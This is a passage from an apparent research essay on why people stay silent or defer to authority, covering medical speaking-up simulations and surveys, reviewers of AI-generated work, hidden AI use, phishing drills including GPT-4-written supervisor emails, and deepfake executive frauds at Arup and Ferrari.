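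Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness predicts this behaviour, which is not specific to obstetrics. In *Young surgeons on speaking up*, an interview study, most of the surgical trainees interviewed said they voiced concerns about a supervisor's plan as questions.

The residents also found ways to cope when their objections failed. Some felt that once they had informed the supervisor, the decision and its consequences were the supervisor's responsibility. One decided that waiting another half hour would probably have made no difference. Residents who argued openly for the caesarean instead looked for allies, such as a charge nurse whose opinion the supervisor would respect. Support from nurses also helped with self-doubt. One resident said it meant not being the only person "on my island" who thought that way.

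They softened their objections partly out of fear of the supervisor, but also because they were still learning and wondered whether they were wrong. One worried about getting a job later. Others did not want the patient to lose confidence in the team, a decent motive that makes it even harder to object bluntly at the bedside.

Eight interviews can show how people soften an objection but not how often they do. The residents were interviewed in the weeks after the simulation, after discussing it in a debriefing, so hindsight may have affected some answers. Garber and colleagues propose that senior doctors learn to recognise indirect warnings, and that a supervisor who only ever hears bare facts should consider what that implies about the relationship. Neither step depends on junior staff becoming braver. In an office, a manager who hears "she was working until March, wasn't she?" could reply,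 "Do you think the profile is wrong?"

### Teaching people to speak up

Hospitals have more often tried to change the junior's behaviour. In *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesia trainees to raise an unanswered concern a second time. A rule like this could make persisting socially easier, because a trainee who repeats an objection is following a procedure rather than starting an argument. The obstacles for trainees included fear of being wrong, embarrassing someone and damaging a relationship. According to Garber and colleagues, some efforts to teach such communication tools have worked and others have not.

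The clearest failure was a workshop for experienced doctors. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) tested a 50-minute workshop on practising anaesthesiologists from five institutions in Boston. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 took it afterwards. The simulation gave them a reason to speak up to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. The workshop made no significant difference to speaking up in any of the three situations.

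*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* lists the obstacles the anesthesiologists mentioned most often: uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes about other members of the team, familiarity with the other person, respect for experience and expected repercussions. Familiarity was also among the things that helped them speak up. A short workshop can teach doctors what to say, but it can do little about doubts over the facts or a long history with a particular surgeon.

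Training did help in a trial reported in *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017). Anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents who had received only general teamwork training. The comparison is fair because both groups received some teaching. Unlike the participants in the Boston trial, these residents were still in training and may have had fewer settled habits to unlearn.

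*A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* tested a longer programme on respiratory therapy students at two Canadian colleges. All of them had classroom teaching, which included phrases for raising an alarm ("I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue"). Half also practised on a screen-based simulation in which they had to use those phrases to persuade a doctor. About two weeks later, each student walked in on an anaesthetist who was failing to get a breathing tube into a patient and would not stop trying. To succeed, the student had to challenge the anaesthetist three times. After the second challenge, the anaesthetist claimed ultimate responsibility for the outcome.

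Among students with the extra practice, 18 of 23 (78%) succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 (70%) without it. The difference was not significant, and its confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 32 points better, so the result is consistent with a sizeable benefit or with none. In a different scenario months later, 56% of each group succeeded. Practice did change what students said at one of the colleges, where all nine who had practised used at least one of the recommended phrases in the first scenario, compared with six of the eleven who had not. But ten of those eleven succeeded anyway.

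The large difference was between the colleges. In the first scenario, 19 of 20 students succeeded at one and 18 of 30 at the other. When the researchers asked why, staff described an instructor at the more successful college who had championed speaking up from the start of the course and often ran simulations. The researchers found nobody in a similar role at the other college. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the two colleges could differ in many other ways. But it is consistent with the surgeon's script, since in both cases someone with authority had made clear that challenges were welcome.

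### Silence from people who noticed nothing

The second scenario in the Canadian trial also showed how easily silence can be misread. A doctor inserting a line into a patient's artery broke sterility rules three times, each time more obviously, and finally took the line out of a rubbish bin and reused it. Many students said nothing. On the videos, some appeared to look straight at the doctor during a violation, and an observer might easily have concluded that they were too intimidated to object.

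In the debriefings, however, these students could not remember the violations. Almost all knew the rule and could explain why breaking it was dangerous. They had been concentrating on the ventilator, which was their own task. Like the nurses who had not noticed the dose of Astroten, they failed at the second of the four steps, so more courage would not have helped them.

People who stay silent because they don't know the rules can also appear to be deferring. A trial by Schmutz, Grande and Sax, described in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting* (2022) of a European conference on medical simulation, helps to separate the two explanations. An actor playing a doctor broke hygiene rules in front of anaesthesia teams. Some teams had received only information about hygiene, while others had also been trained in speaking up. If everyone knows the rules, a difference between the teams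 is more likely to come from willingness or skill in raising the problem. An earlier poster on the trial, *U can’t touch this* (2017), is listed as unpublished. Conference presentations are weak evidence, so the design is more useful here than any result.

More recent studies have not settled whether training works. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a Swiss trial by Stutz and colleagues that compared simulation training with a training video for 85 operating-room doctors and nurses. Neither format improved participants' sense that they could safely raise a concern. The simulation group reported being more willing to speak up, but this may not predict what they would do, since nearly everyone in Hofling's questionnaire group also said they would speak up. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality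 Simulation Speak-Up Training Program*, a 2025 study, tested virtual reality training with novice nurses. It lacked full random assignment, so differences between the groups may have causes other than the training.

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* tested whether a short writing task would make students more likely to challenge a senior anaesthetist. The task had no significant effect. Thirty-eight of the 59 students directly challenged the anaesthetist, and those under a heavier mental load did so more often, which surprised the researchers.

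### Why an invitation might do more than a workshop

A workshop trains the junior but doesn't change the senior. Someone may come back with phrases for raising a concern, but the consultant may never have heard them and may dislike interruptions. An invitation to object comes from the senior, whose reaction the junior fears, and it comes just before the junior needs it. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the invitation lowers the social penalty for objecting (S) and the extra penalty for being wrong (W), and raises the chance that somebody will heed the objection (h).

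*The ideal-reality gap*, a 2026 study of nurse managers, similarly suggests that a leader who asks for people's views signals that speaking up is welcome, while a manager who takes concerns as a challenge to authority may stifle them. The manager in the Polish example who said that overrides "attract questions" was using a mild version of the surgeon's discouraging script, perhaps without meaning to.

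The evidence is too mixed to conclude that invitations work and training doesn't. One training trial succeeded, and the open consultant in *Power and conflict* did not produce a clear improvement. The participants also differed. The surgeon's script worked on medical students who faced an obvious error, while the Boston workshop was for experienced specialists who were often unsure whether there was a problem. None of these experiments was a fair test, which would train half of a group of juniors, then have the senior invite objections from half of the trained and half of the untrained ones, and say nothing either way to the rest.

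Using actors and mannequins could also skew the results in either direction. An actor cannot block anyone's career, so a simulation probably leaves out some of the fear that keeps people quiet at work. But no real patient can die, which removes a strong reason to speak up. One of the obstetrics residents said, "I couldn't watch a baby die." Another pointed out that on a real ward they could have turned to a charge nurse, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses could turn to colleagues. The Canadian students knew that the study was about speaking up, which presumably made them more willing to do it.

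For these reasons, the percentages should not be applied to a job centre or a software company. The finding that 30% of discouraged students challenged the surgeon is weak evidence of how many caseworkers would contradict a manager. Comparisons within a randomised experiment are more dependable, because both groups face the same mannequin and actor, but someone still has to check whether the effect holds among colleagues who will still be working together next year.

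## Surveys and interviews on staying silent at work

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask a thousand people about their actual colleagues, whereas a simulation might test a few dozen people on one staged mistake. But with a questionnaire, the researchers have to rely on people's own accounts of what they do.

### Changing one detail at a time

Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, surveyed 1,013 people who worked in Swiss cancer care, most of them nurses. Each participant read four short invented stories in which a colleague made a mistake that could harm a patient, and rated how likely they would be to speak up on a scale from 1 to 7. Schwappach and Gehring counted anyone who answered above 4 as likely to speak up.

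They wrote eight versions of each story, and the answers depended heavily on the version:

| Mistake in the story | Would speak up, lowest version | Would speak up, highest version |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription not checked properly | 74% | 96% |
| Missed hand disinfection | 45% | 81% |
| Broken safety rule in preparing medication | 82% | 94% |
| Broken safety rule in a lumbar puncture | 59% | 92% |

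The versions differed in three details, each with two settings. In the lumbar puncture story (a needle into the lower back), the doctor was senior or junior, the patient was or wasn't paying attention, and the violation was new or repeated. That makes eight versions, and each participant read one, chosen at random. Four versions have a senior doctor and four a junior one, with the same mix of the other details in both sets. If people who read about a senior doctor are less willing to speak up, the doctor's rank is the likely reason, because nothing else differs systematically.

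Seniority lowered willingness in that story by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. This estimate already accounts for how uncomfortable people expected to feel, so the full effect of rank may be larger. When the colleague was a nurse preparing medication, seniority made no measurable difference.

In some stories, participants were less willing to speak up in front of others, whether to correct a senior doctor's prescription with several other staff in the room or to mention hand disinfection while the patient was watching. They were also less willing to raise a broken medication rule if someone had already discussed it with the nurse, apparently because they expected to have no effect.

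Staff without managerial roles judged the mistakes to be about as dangerous as managers did, but they reported more discomfort about speaking up and more difficulty deciding what to do. Once the analysis allowed for those two feelings, being a manager made no measurable difference to willingness. Lower-ranked staff apparently saw the same danger and found it harder to mention. (Nobody can assign people's own rank at random, so other differences between the groups could play a part.)

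People who would speak up in one story were only slightly more likely than others to speak up in another, with correlations of around 0.3. Hiring braver people would therefore probably not solve the problem.

### Students and residents facing a senior doctor

Medical students in Graz, Austria, gave much bleaker answers to a similar story. In *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, Schwappach, Sendlhofer and colleagues (2019) asked them to imagine a ward round on which the senior doctor in charge is about to examine a surgical wound without gloves or without disinfecting his hands. On average, the students rated the risk to the patient at 4.9 out of 7, their discomfort about speaking up at 6.0, and their likelihood of speaking up at 2.3. Everyone read the same version, so the survey can't separate the effect of the doctor's rank from that of the patient's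 presence or the students' own position.

The students who found the scene most realistic were the least likely to say they would speak up, perhaps because they had seen something like it happen and knew how they had reacted.

Of the students, 61% said they had kept a safety concern to themselves at least once in the previous four weeks, and 43% said they had stayed silent in that period when they had information that might have prevented an incident. More advanced students withheld concerns more often, but they also noticed more rule violations, so they had more occasions to stay silent.

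When the students were asked what held them back, 69% chose the difficulty of predicting how the other person would react. Their comments suggest why. One wrote, "No student would ever dare to speak up to a doctor". Another had told a senior doctor that his elbow had touched the X-ray machine. The doctor was grumpy at first, but he changed into sterile clothes and then told the whole room to treat the student as a role model.

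For *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats*, Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues (2017) surveyed interns and residents at six academic medical centres in the United States. One scenario described a clinician breaking sterility while placing a central catheter, a tube that goes into a large vein. Murphy reports in *To err is human. To speak up?* that about nine in ten respondents said they would speak up if the clinician were a nurse, an intern or another resident, but only about six in ten said they would if it were an attending.

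In the other story, the clinician is texting during a ward round. Only 9% would say anything to an attending who did this. Even among residents who thought the patient could be seriously harmed, 20% would challenge an attending about texting, compared with 71% about the catheter.

William Martinez told Murphy that residents may expect more of a confrontation when the behaviour looks deliberate and reflects on someone's character. The same distinction could apply to AI-made work. Telling a manager that a figure in a report is wrong is like pointing out the broken sterility, while saying that the report looks like an unread AI draft is more like mentioning the phone.

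The residents considered all four ranks, so they could see the comparison, and some may have exaggerated the differences. The Swiss participants read only one version of each story, which made the study's purpose harder to guess.

### The reasons people give

Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies, most of which used interviews or surveys. Several of the recurring reasons for silence match the terms of the inequality given earlier for when a reviewer objects:

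- It isn't clear that anything is wrong (a low p).
- Nothing will change anyway (a low h).
- The other person may retaliate, or there will be a conflict (a high S).
- Speaking up could make the speaker look incompetent (a high W).

The attitude of the team's leader also comes up repeatedly, and it plausibly affects the last three.

People can also have power over colleagues without outranking them. Some junior doctors depended so much on experienced nurses that they hesitated to refuse the nurses' requests, even when they strongly disagreed. Some nurses took a concern about a colleague to someone else, such as a nurse manager. That may protect the patient if there is time, but the colleague may never hear the objection.

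The review can't show which reason matters most, because a reason many people mention may still have little effect on what they do. People may also be more willing to say "I wasn't sure" than "I was afraid".

### AI-made work from a boss or a colleague

Research on offices that use generative AI is newer, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, for example, reports a survey that the coaching company ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025. Of 1,150 US desk workers, 40% said they had received "workslop" in the past month, meaning AI-generated material that looks like good work but lacks the substance to be useful. BetterUp advertises its own platform as part of the solution, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

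The most relevant evidence from this project is one person's account, quoted in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity* (MacLellan, 2025). A project manager received poor AI-made work from a supervisor, "felt uncomfortable confronting her about its poor quality", and redid it without raising the problem. Fixing the work silently protects the finished product, but it gives the supervisor no reason to do better next time, and anyone who looks at the result will conclude that the AI did a decent job.

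Fortune (2025) reported that a third of people who receive workslop tell their teammates about it. Telling a teammate is easier than telling the sender, as the nurses in Okuyama and colleagues' review also seem to have found. A survey by the résumé company Zety found that 55% of workers had received workslop from a manager or supervisor, which suggests that workers often have the chance to object to a boss. The survey figure doesn't show how many did.

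A much more detailed study comes from Microsoft, which sells AI tools. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague sends them work done with AI. About 64% of respondents said the sender should read and verify the work before sending it, and 16.6% objected to colleagues who treated the model's answer as final and would not challenge it.

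The 16.6% probably underestimates how many people hold this view, because the question was open-ended and the figure includes only those who thought to mention it. The view is also a standard people set for others. Someone can resent a colleague's deference to AI without ever telling them, and may be just as deferential themselves.

Several respondents described AI as a new source of pressure. One employee called it "insulting" when a colleague used an AI's legal analysis to argue against them in their own field. The colleague was citing the model as an authority, much as an employee might say "the boss agrees with me". Another complained of colleagues who ran a generic AI review instead of a human code review. A third said everyone dumped their work into AI, and admitted doing it too, "because they tell me to".

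### When disagreement needs an explanation

In some jobs the AI's recommendation becomes the default, and anyone who overrides it has to justify doing so. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director said the team usually went with the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to push back, and added, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." A reviewer with a vague doubt could easily decide it wasn't worth defending, even if nobody had told them to defer.

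A crew member at a chain that used an AI system to schedule shifts said that someone came in to check whether staff were following it. Staff would follow it for a while, then go back to doing what they preferred. They didn't object openly, so whoever maintained the system may never have learned why they disliked it.

The clinicians in the same study had more freedom than the bankers, because evaluating and overriding the AI was an expected part of their job. A radiologist said humans still made the final call. Some bankers thought the lending software had missed important circumstances, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster, but they had few ways to record an exception and still had to explain the refusal to the customer.

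Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these arrangements is, and the three groups did different work with different software. The interviews still give some support to the earlier proposal that reviewers should have to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

### Hiding AI use and hiding doubt

A reviewer who doesn't know that AI produced a piece of work may not know which errors to look for. Objecting to the work also means criticising the colleague who seems to have written it.

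The largest survey on this subject is part of *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to TechInformed. The university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57% of employees say they hide their AI use and present AI-generated work as their own.

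Other surveys produce very different figures. Fortune (2026) reported a software vendor's survey in which the share of US workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. In Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026), only 15% of respondents said they had used AI without telling their manager.

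The wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who pastes an AI-written paragraph into a report may count this as presenting AI work as their own but not as keeping a secret from the manager. Answers also vary by country. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) country summaries, 43% in New Zealand and 87% in China said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. Workers in the two countries may behave differently or may differ in how embarrassing they find the admission.

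People sometimes hide AI use for reasons other than social pressure. About 5% of the Microsoft respondents rejected the idea that AI use needs special disclosure or thought that failing to use AI was the real lapse. But some people hide it from particular audiences. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, including one with a software developer who said that the developers shared their AI methods freely with each other, but "We completely hide it from management and our product people".

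People also use AI to hide doubt from their seniors. A medical student described asking a medical AI tool "questions I'm too nervous to ask in real life", and checking a diagnosis and treatment plan with it before presenting them to the attending. This may be a good way to learn and could give a nervous student the confidence to raise a concern. But if the tool is wrong, the attending hears a confident plan instead of a hesitant question, and has less reason to check it closely.

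Van Nuenen and colleagues found that AI could be hiding someone's uncertainty in 30.4% of the interviews, and that the person created or allowed this in 93% of those cases. Only 11% of these interviewees described it explicitly. A language model did most of the coding and inferred the other cases from remarks such as "I turn to AI when I'm stuck", which need not involve hiding anything.

The interviewer was Anthropic's Claude, an AI with no power over the interviewees' careers. That may have made them more candid than they would have been with a manager, but nobody observed them at work to check.

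### What people say and what they do

The earlier experiments give reason to doubt people's predictions of their own behavior. Hofling's telephone call is the clearest case, since nearly everyone who received it complied, although almost all of those who only heard it described said they would refuse. In the surgical experiment, 82% of encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of discouraged students, so much can depend on a tone of voice that a written story leaves out.

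None of these comparisons asked people what they would do and then watched the same people do it. Schwappach and Gehring acknowledge they don't know whether their participants' answers match their behaviour. Participants had time to think and may have wanted to look responsible, both of which would make them seem more willing to speak up than they are. But people also tend to overestimate how bad an unpleasant experience will feel, so some may speak up when they expected to stay silent.

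Answers to questions about the past can also be unreliable. In an earlier survey of staff at the Graz hospital, nearly everyone reported having spoken up in the previous four weeks, which Schwappach and colleagues interpreted as people giving the answer that sounded best. Yet 42% of the staff also admitted having stayed silent. Both answers can be true, since a nurse may correct a colleague one day and let a consultant's mistake pass on another. Admissions of silence are somewhat more believable because they make the person look worse.

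### People who don't answer

Many people invited to these surveys did not take part. If they differ from those who did, the results can be badly wrong. The table shows how far off the results could be by assuming that either none or all of the missing people would have given the answer in question.

| Survey and answer | Response rate | Among those who answered | Possible range for everyone invited |
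|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cancer care: would speak up, average of all stories | 65% | 81% | 53% to 88% |
| US residents: would correct an attending over sterility | 47% | about 60% | 28% to 81% |
| Graz students: withheld a concern in the past four weeks | 21% | 61% | 13% to 92% |

(The Graz paper gives its response rate as 24%, but 326 of 1,524 is 21%.)

The extremes are unlikely, but smaller differences would also change the result. If 40% of the residents who didn't respond would correct an attending, the figure for all residents would be 0.47 × 60% + 0.53 × 40%, or about 49%, instead of 60%.

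It is hard to tell whether these answers overstate or understate how often people stay silent. In the Swiss hospitals, department heads or study staff handed out the questionnaires. The answers were anonymous, but someone afraid to contradict the head of department may also be wary of a form the head hands over. On the other hand, an angry student may be especially keen to describe a bad ward.

Interviews select people even more strongly. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 200 Microsoft employees to be interviewed and chose 22 of the 35 who expressed interest. BetterUp's page invites readers to share their workslop stories, but someone who told their boss about a bad report and got a corrected version an hour later has less of a story to tell. Such accounts can show that a kind of silence exists, but not how common it is.

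Differences between answers from the same people are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Among the residents who responded, willingness to correct a peer was about 30 percentage points higher than willingness to correct an attending. To cancel out that difference, the residents who didn't respond would have to be about 27 points more willing to correct an attending than a peer, which is hard to believe.

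## Phishing drills and fraud by people posing as the boss

Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link, opening a harmful file or giving away a password, usually by email. In a phishing drill, an employer sends its staff a harmless imitation and records who clicks and who reports it. Drills therefore show how people act in their own inbox on an ordinary working day, unlike surveys that ask what they would do about a colleague's mistake.

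Some of these fake emails seem to come from a manager or an official body, which puts the employee in a similar position to someone reviewing AI output that a manager has backed.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes a phishing drill that ran for 15 months at a large company and involved 14,773 employees. The fake emails arrived among the real ones. Software recorded who clicked a link, submitted a password or enabled macros (small programs) in an attachment. Anyone who did any of these saw a web page about phishing. Employees could report suspicious emails with a button in their email program.

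### Conflicting results on authority

Researchers disagree about whether people are more likely to click when an email appeals to authority. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, studied a drill that sent nine fake emails to about 62,000 employees. They rated each email for signs of authority and urgency, and found that signs of authority made employees more likely to click. But Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, found that authority lowered compliance in a field experiment on 2,624 students.

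Wright and colleagues also found that people were more vulnerable to techniques that left them a lot of choice. An order leaves very little choice, so a student who gets one from a stranger may become suspicious or ignore it.

The result of Williams and colleagues is less precise than the sample of 62,000 employees suggests, because the study used only nine emails. An email about an unpaid fine, for example, differs from one about a parcel in much more than its tone. If the authoritative emails happened to be about more worrying subjects, testing more employees with the same emails would not reveal the problem.

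All nine also came from invented outside organisations. An employee who clicks on an official-looking email may be worried about missing a deadline, but the sender has no say over the employee's promotion. The drill therefore tested trust in official-looking messages more than deference to a boss.

Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *Breaching the Human Firewall*, ran a laboratory test because the field studies available at the time contradicted each other. They showed 121 students 12 emails, some genuine and some fraudulent, and asked how strongly they agreed that it was okay to click on the link. On a five-point scale, students rated emails that used authority about a third of a point safer than emails that mentioned a limited offer or said that other people had already accepted. But they rated the authority emails only 0.2 points safer than emails with no persuasion technique,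 a gap that chance could explain.

Students did no better than chance at telling a fraudulent email from a genuine one when the fraudulent email was tailored to them and also used authority. They had no boss to offend, so any effect of authority must have worked through their beliefs, which is how informational influence works.

*Spotlight on Phishing*, by Quinkert, Degeling and Holz, analysed 429,418 drill emails that a consulting company had sent to the staff of 77 clients. The emails that used authority referred to hierarchies, for instance by posing as a superior. The paper concluded that authority was the most successful psychological cue, but its own counts give this little support. Staff clicked on 14.13% of the emails that used authority, compared with 13.90% of all emails and 15.15% of those that asked for help.

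Certain combinations had much higher click rates, such as 34% for emails that used authority, pressure, curiosity and trust together. But about four in five authority emails also applied pressure, so it is hard to say what authority contributed. Click rates also fell from 19% in the first phase of the training to 11% in the second, so if the consultants sent a larger share of the authority emails in the second phase, the overall counts would make these emails seem less effective than they were.

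A more recent drill found no meaningful relation between unsafe clicks and an email's use of authority or urgency. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes sending more than 13,000 emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies during 2024. Appeals for help and emails that seemed to come from inside the company worked slightly better than others. Tóth and colleagues suspect that staff had become familiar with the more obvious tactics.

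They also applied the label "authority" to most of their 31 emails, including a DHL delivery notice and an invitation to a Zoom webinar, which few people would be afraid to ignore. In this research, "authority" can mean anything from a courier to a chief executive, so some studies that seem to contradict each other may have tested different things.

### An email from the employee's own supervisor

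*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a phishing drill run with the security team of a large public university. Each of 9,129 employees was sent one of six emails. GPT-4, an AI model, wrote three of them, and a communications professional given the same instructions wrote the other three. All six asked the reader, with some urgency, to follow a link and enter some information.

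| Apparent sender and topic | Writer | Clicked | Entered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's supervisor, about professional development | AI | 21.34% | 11.07% |
| The employee's supervisor, about professional development | Human | 21.67% | 10.64% |
| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | AI | 10.34% | 4.19% |
| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | Human | 6.66% | 2.51% |
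| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | AI | 4.84% | 0.93% |
| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | Human | 4.47% | 1.18% |

The AI posed as a supervisor about as successfully as the professional did. Across both versions, 21.5% of recipients clicked on the supervisor's email and 4.7% on the job offer. People also opened the supervisor's email more often, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Of those who opened each email, 35% clicked on the supervisor's and 9% on the job offer.

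The emails also asked for different things, which weakens this as evidence of deference. Supervisors often ask about professional development, whereas job offers were the most common phishing scam at this university. By coincidence, some recipients had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day.

Employees who supervised other people clicked on the email from their own supervisor almost as often as everyone else (19% compared with 22%). They were less likely to go on to enter information (6.5% compared with 11.7%), perhaps because they were less deferential or more experienced. Only three of the 444 supervisors who got the offer of casual remote work clicked on it. People in senior posts have little reason to want such work, which again suggests that the email's topic mattered a lot.

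Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 employees who had entered information, and 34 replied. They agreed most strongly, with an average of 4.77 out of 5, that the internal email address made them trust the message. Urgency averaged only 3.43. In their comments, some said they felt pressure to finish the task promptly because the email appeared to come from their supervisor.

Respondents reported some social pressure, but they mostly described believing the message. With a response rate of 7%, the questionnaire can't show how common either reason was. People may also find it easier to say that an address fooled them than that their boss makes them nervous.

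A cleaner test would send all staff the same request about professional development. A randomly chosen half would get it from their supervisor, and the rest from a peer they know equally well. The difference in clicks would show how much the sender's rank mattered but not why, because employees may find such a request both more believable and harder to refuse when it comes from a supervisor.

### Clicks, reports and training

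Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined what an employer can learn from years of drill records. They used data from 17 campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020, which sent 192,840 emails to 19,341 employees. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported 5.6%.

At least 82% of the emails therefore got neither response. Most of those employees probably never read the message, since only about 35% of emails were opened in the campaigns that tracked this. But the figures don't distinguish an employee who read the email, rang the supposed sender and then deleted it from one who never opened it.

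The records also make it hard to judge whether training works. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues estimate that most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as technical skill or job pressure, rather than failed training or a habit of clicking. They estimate that clicking on one email, and seeing the training page that followed, raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

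The usual training page made people slightly more likely to report phishing emails but no more careful about clicking, possibly because nothing bad happened to those who clicked. They saw a friendly page and went back to work. The increase nearly disappeared when the page explained why the reader had fallen for the email and how to report such emails.

Lain and colleagues also found that voluntary training after a click made employees more susceptible. Results were better at the 20 companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, where anyone who failed a drill had to complete a short course. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. However, training was compulsory for everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also ranged from two that fooled nobody to one with a 36% success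 rate, so a different mix of emails could change the monthly figure even if staff had learned nothing.

The reporting button produced more encouraging results. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues reported thousands of suspicious emails from hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. They reported the simulated emails so quickly that a company could detect a new campaign within minutes of its launch. A company can benefit even if most employees report nothing, because only a few have to press the button.

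Pressing the button is also socially easy, because the message goes to a security team and the manager named on the email doesn't have to find out that someone doubted it.

### Asking the apparent sender

Most phishing drills test whether someone clicks, which takes a second. Fraudsters who pose as an executive often want a bank transfer, which takes longer and gives the employee time to call the real executive. The employee has to use a number they already had or can find in the staff directory. Replying to the message doesn't verify the request, because the fraudster may answer.

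Drill records are a poor guide to whether people make that call. The university's system in the supervisor experiment logged opened emails, clicks, replies, reports and entered information, but it could not log a quick question in a corridor. Many employees also click before they have much chance to ask anyone. In the consulting company's data, about 71% of clicks with available times came within five minutes of opening the email. Those employees clicked after little more than a minute on average.

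The university employees commonly said they had checked the email's sender address and wording. Only one said they had not examined it at all. Employees can do both checks without speaking to anyone, and neither works well against a message that appears to come from a real internal account and has no spelling mistakes.

Williams and colleagues held six focus groups at a second organisation to explore how the work environment affects people's handling of phishing, including whether they query a message. Focus groups can reveal obstacles that a click log doesn't record, such as a manager who is travelling or is known to dislike interruptions. They can't show how often such obstacles stop someone from asking.

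Asking can also seem insulting. For *Pretty Good Persuasion*, Weirich and Sasse (2001) interviewed people about how they used passwords at work. Sharing a password with a close colleague could be a sign of trust, so refusing risked suggesting that the colleague was untrustworthy. People who followed the rules carefully could come across as paranoid.

An employee who calls a manager to ask "Was that really you?" may worry about seeming distrustful, as the ferry passengers may have worried about how they would seem to the man who recommended the lottery. But sharing passwords and making payments are different habits, and a finance department may regard a phone call as routine.

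Calling a manager back to ask whether they sent a message is in one respect easier than objecting to a decision, because the employee only needs a yes or a no and doesn't have to persuade the manager that they made a mistake. In the earlier inequality for when a reviewer objects, this makes h, the chance that the objection succeeds, close to 1.

Suppose the social costs are the same as in the less friendly office of that example, with S = 5 for asking at all and W = 20 for asking when nothing was wrong. An employee should then call if the chance of fraud is greater than

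25 ÷ (V + 20)

where V is what stopping the fraud is worth to the employee. If V is 100, the threshold is about 21%. If V is 10,000, it is about 0.25%, so even a faint suspicion justifies a call. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the payment should matter so much.

However, the employee's V can be very different from the company's loss. Someone who expects no blame for following an instruction, and some embarrassment for doubting it, may treat a million-dollar transfer as though V were 100. And an employee who suspects nothing won't call, however friendly the manager is.

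### Cloned voices and faces

Fraudsters can now reassure a suspicious employee with false evidence. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing. The doubts went away after a video call with AI-generated deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

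The police account points mainly to deception rather than fear of a senior executive. The employee noticed a warning sign, but then a call provided what looked like very good evidence that the request was real. The fraudsters had arranged the call, so it was no more independent than a reply to the original email.

The call also had something in common with Asch's classroom, where everyone except the participant was working for the experimenter. When several familiar people treat a request as normal, it becomes more believable and more awkward to question. It isn't clear from the public account how much the awkwardness contributed.

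Singapore police described a similar case in 2025. A finance director at a multinational company transferred about US$499,000 after a video call with people who appeared to be the company's executives, and became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for more. The victim was senior, so inexperience or low rank cannot fully explain these frauds.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped an attempted fraud by asking the caller a question. Bloomberg reported that the executive had received messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, followed by a phone call that convincingly imitated his voice. The executive grew suspicious, apologised for needing to confirm who was calling, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

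The executive apologised even while suspecting that the caller was an impostor, as Brown and Levinson would expect of someone softening a threat to a superior's standing. But the question about the book was direct, and the caller could not deflect it with a vague answer. The question also depended on a recent private conversation. A clerk who has never met the chief executive could not ask a question like that, and would have to call back on a known number or ask someone else.

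A single success can't show how often verification questions work. Companies have little reason to publicise a fraud attempt that cost them nothing, while a loss of US$25 million is hard to keep quiet, so the known cases probably include too few employees who asked such questions.

### Telling deception from fear

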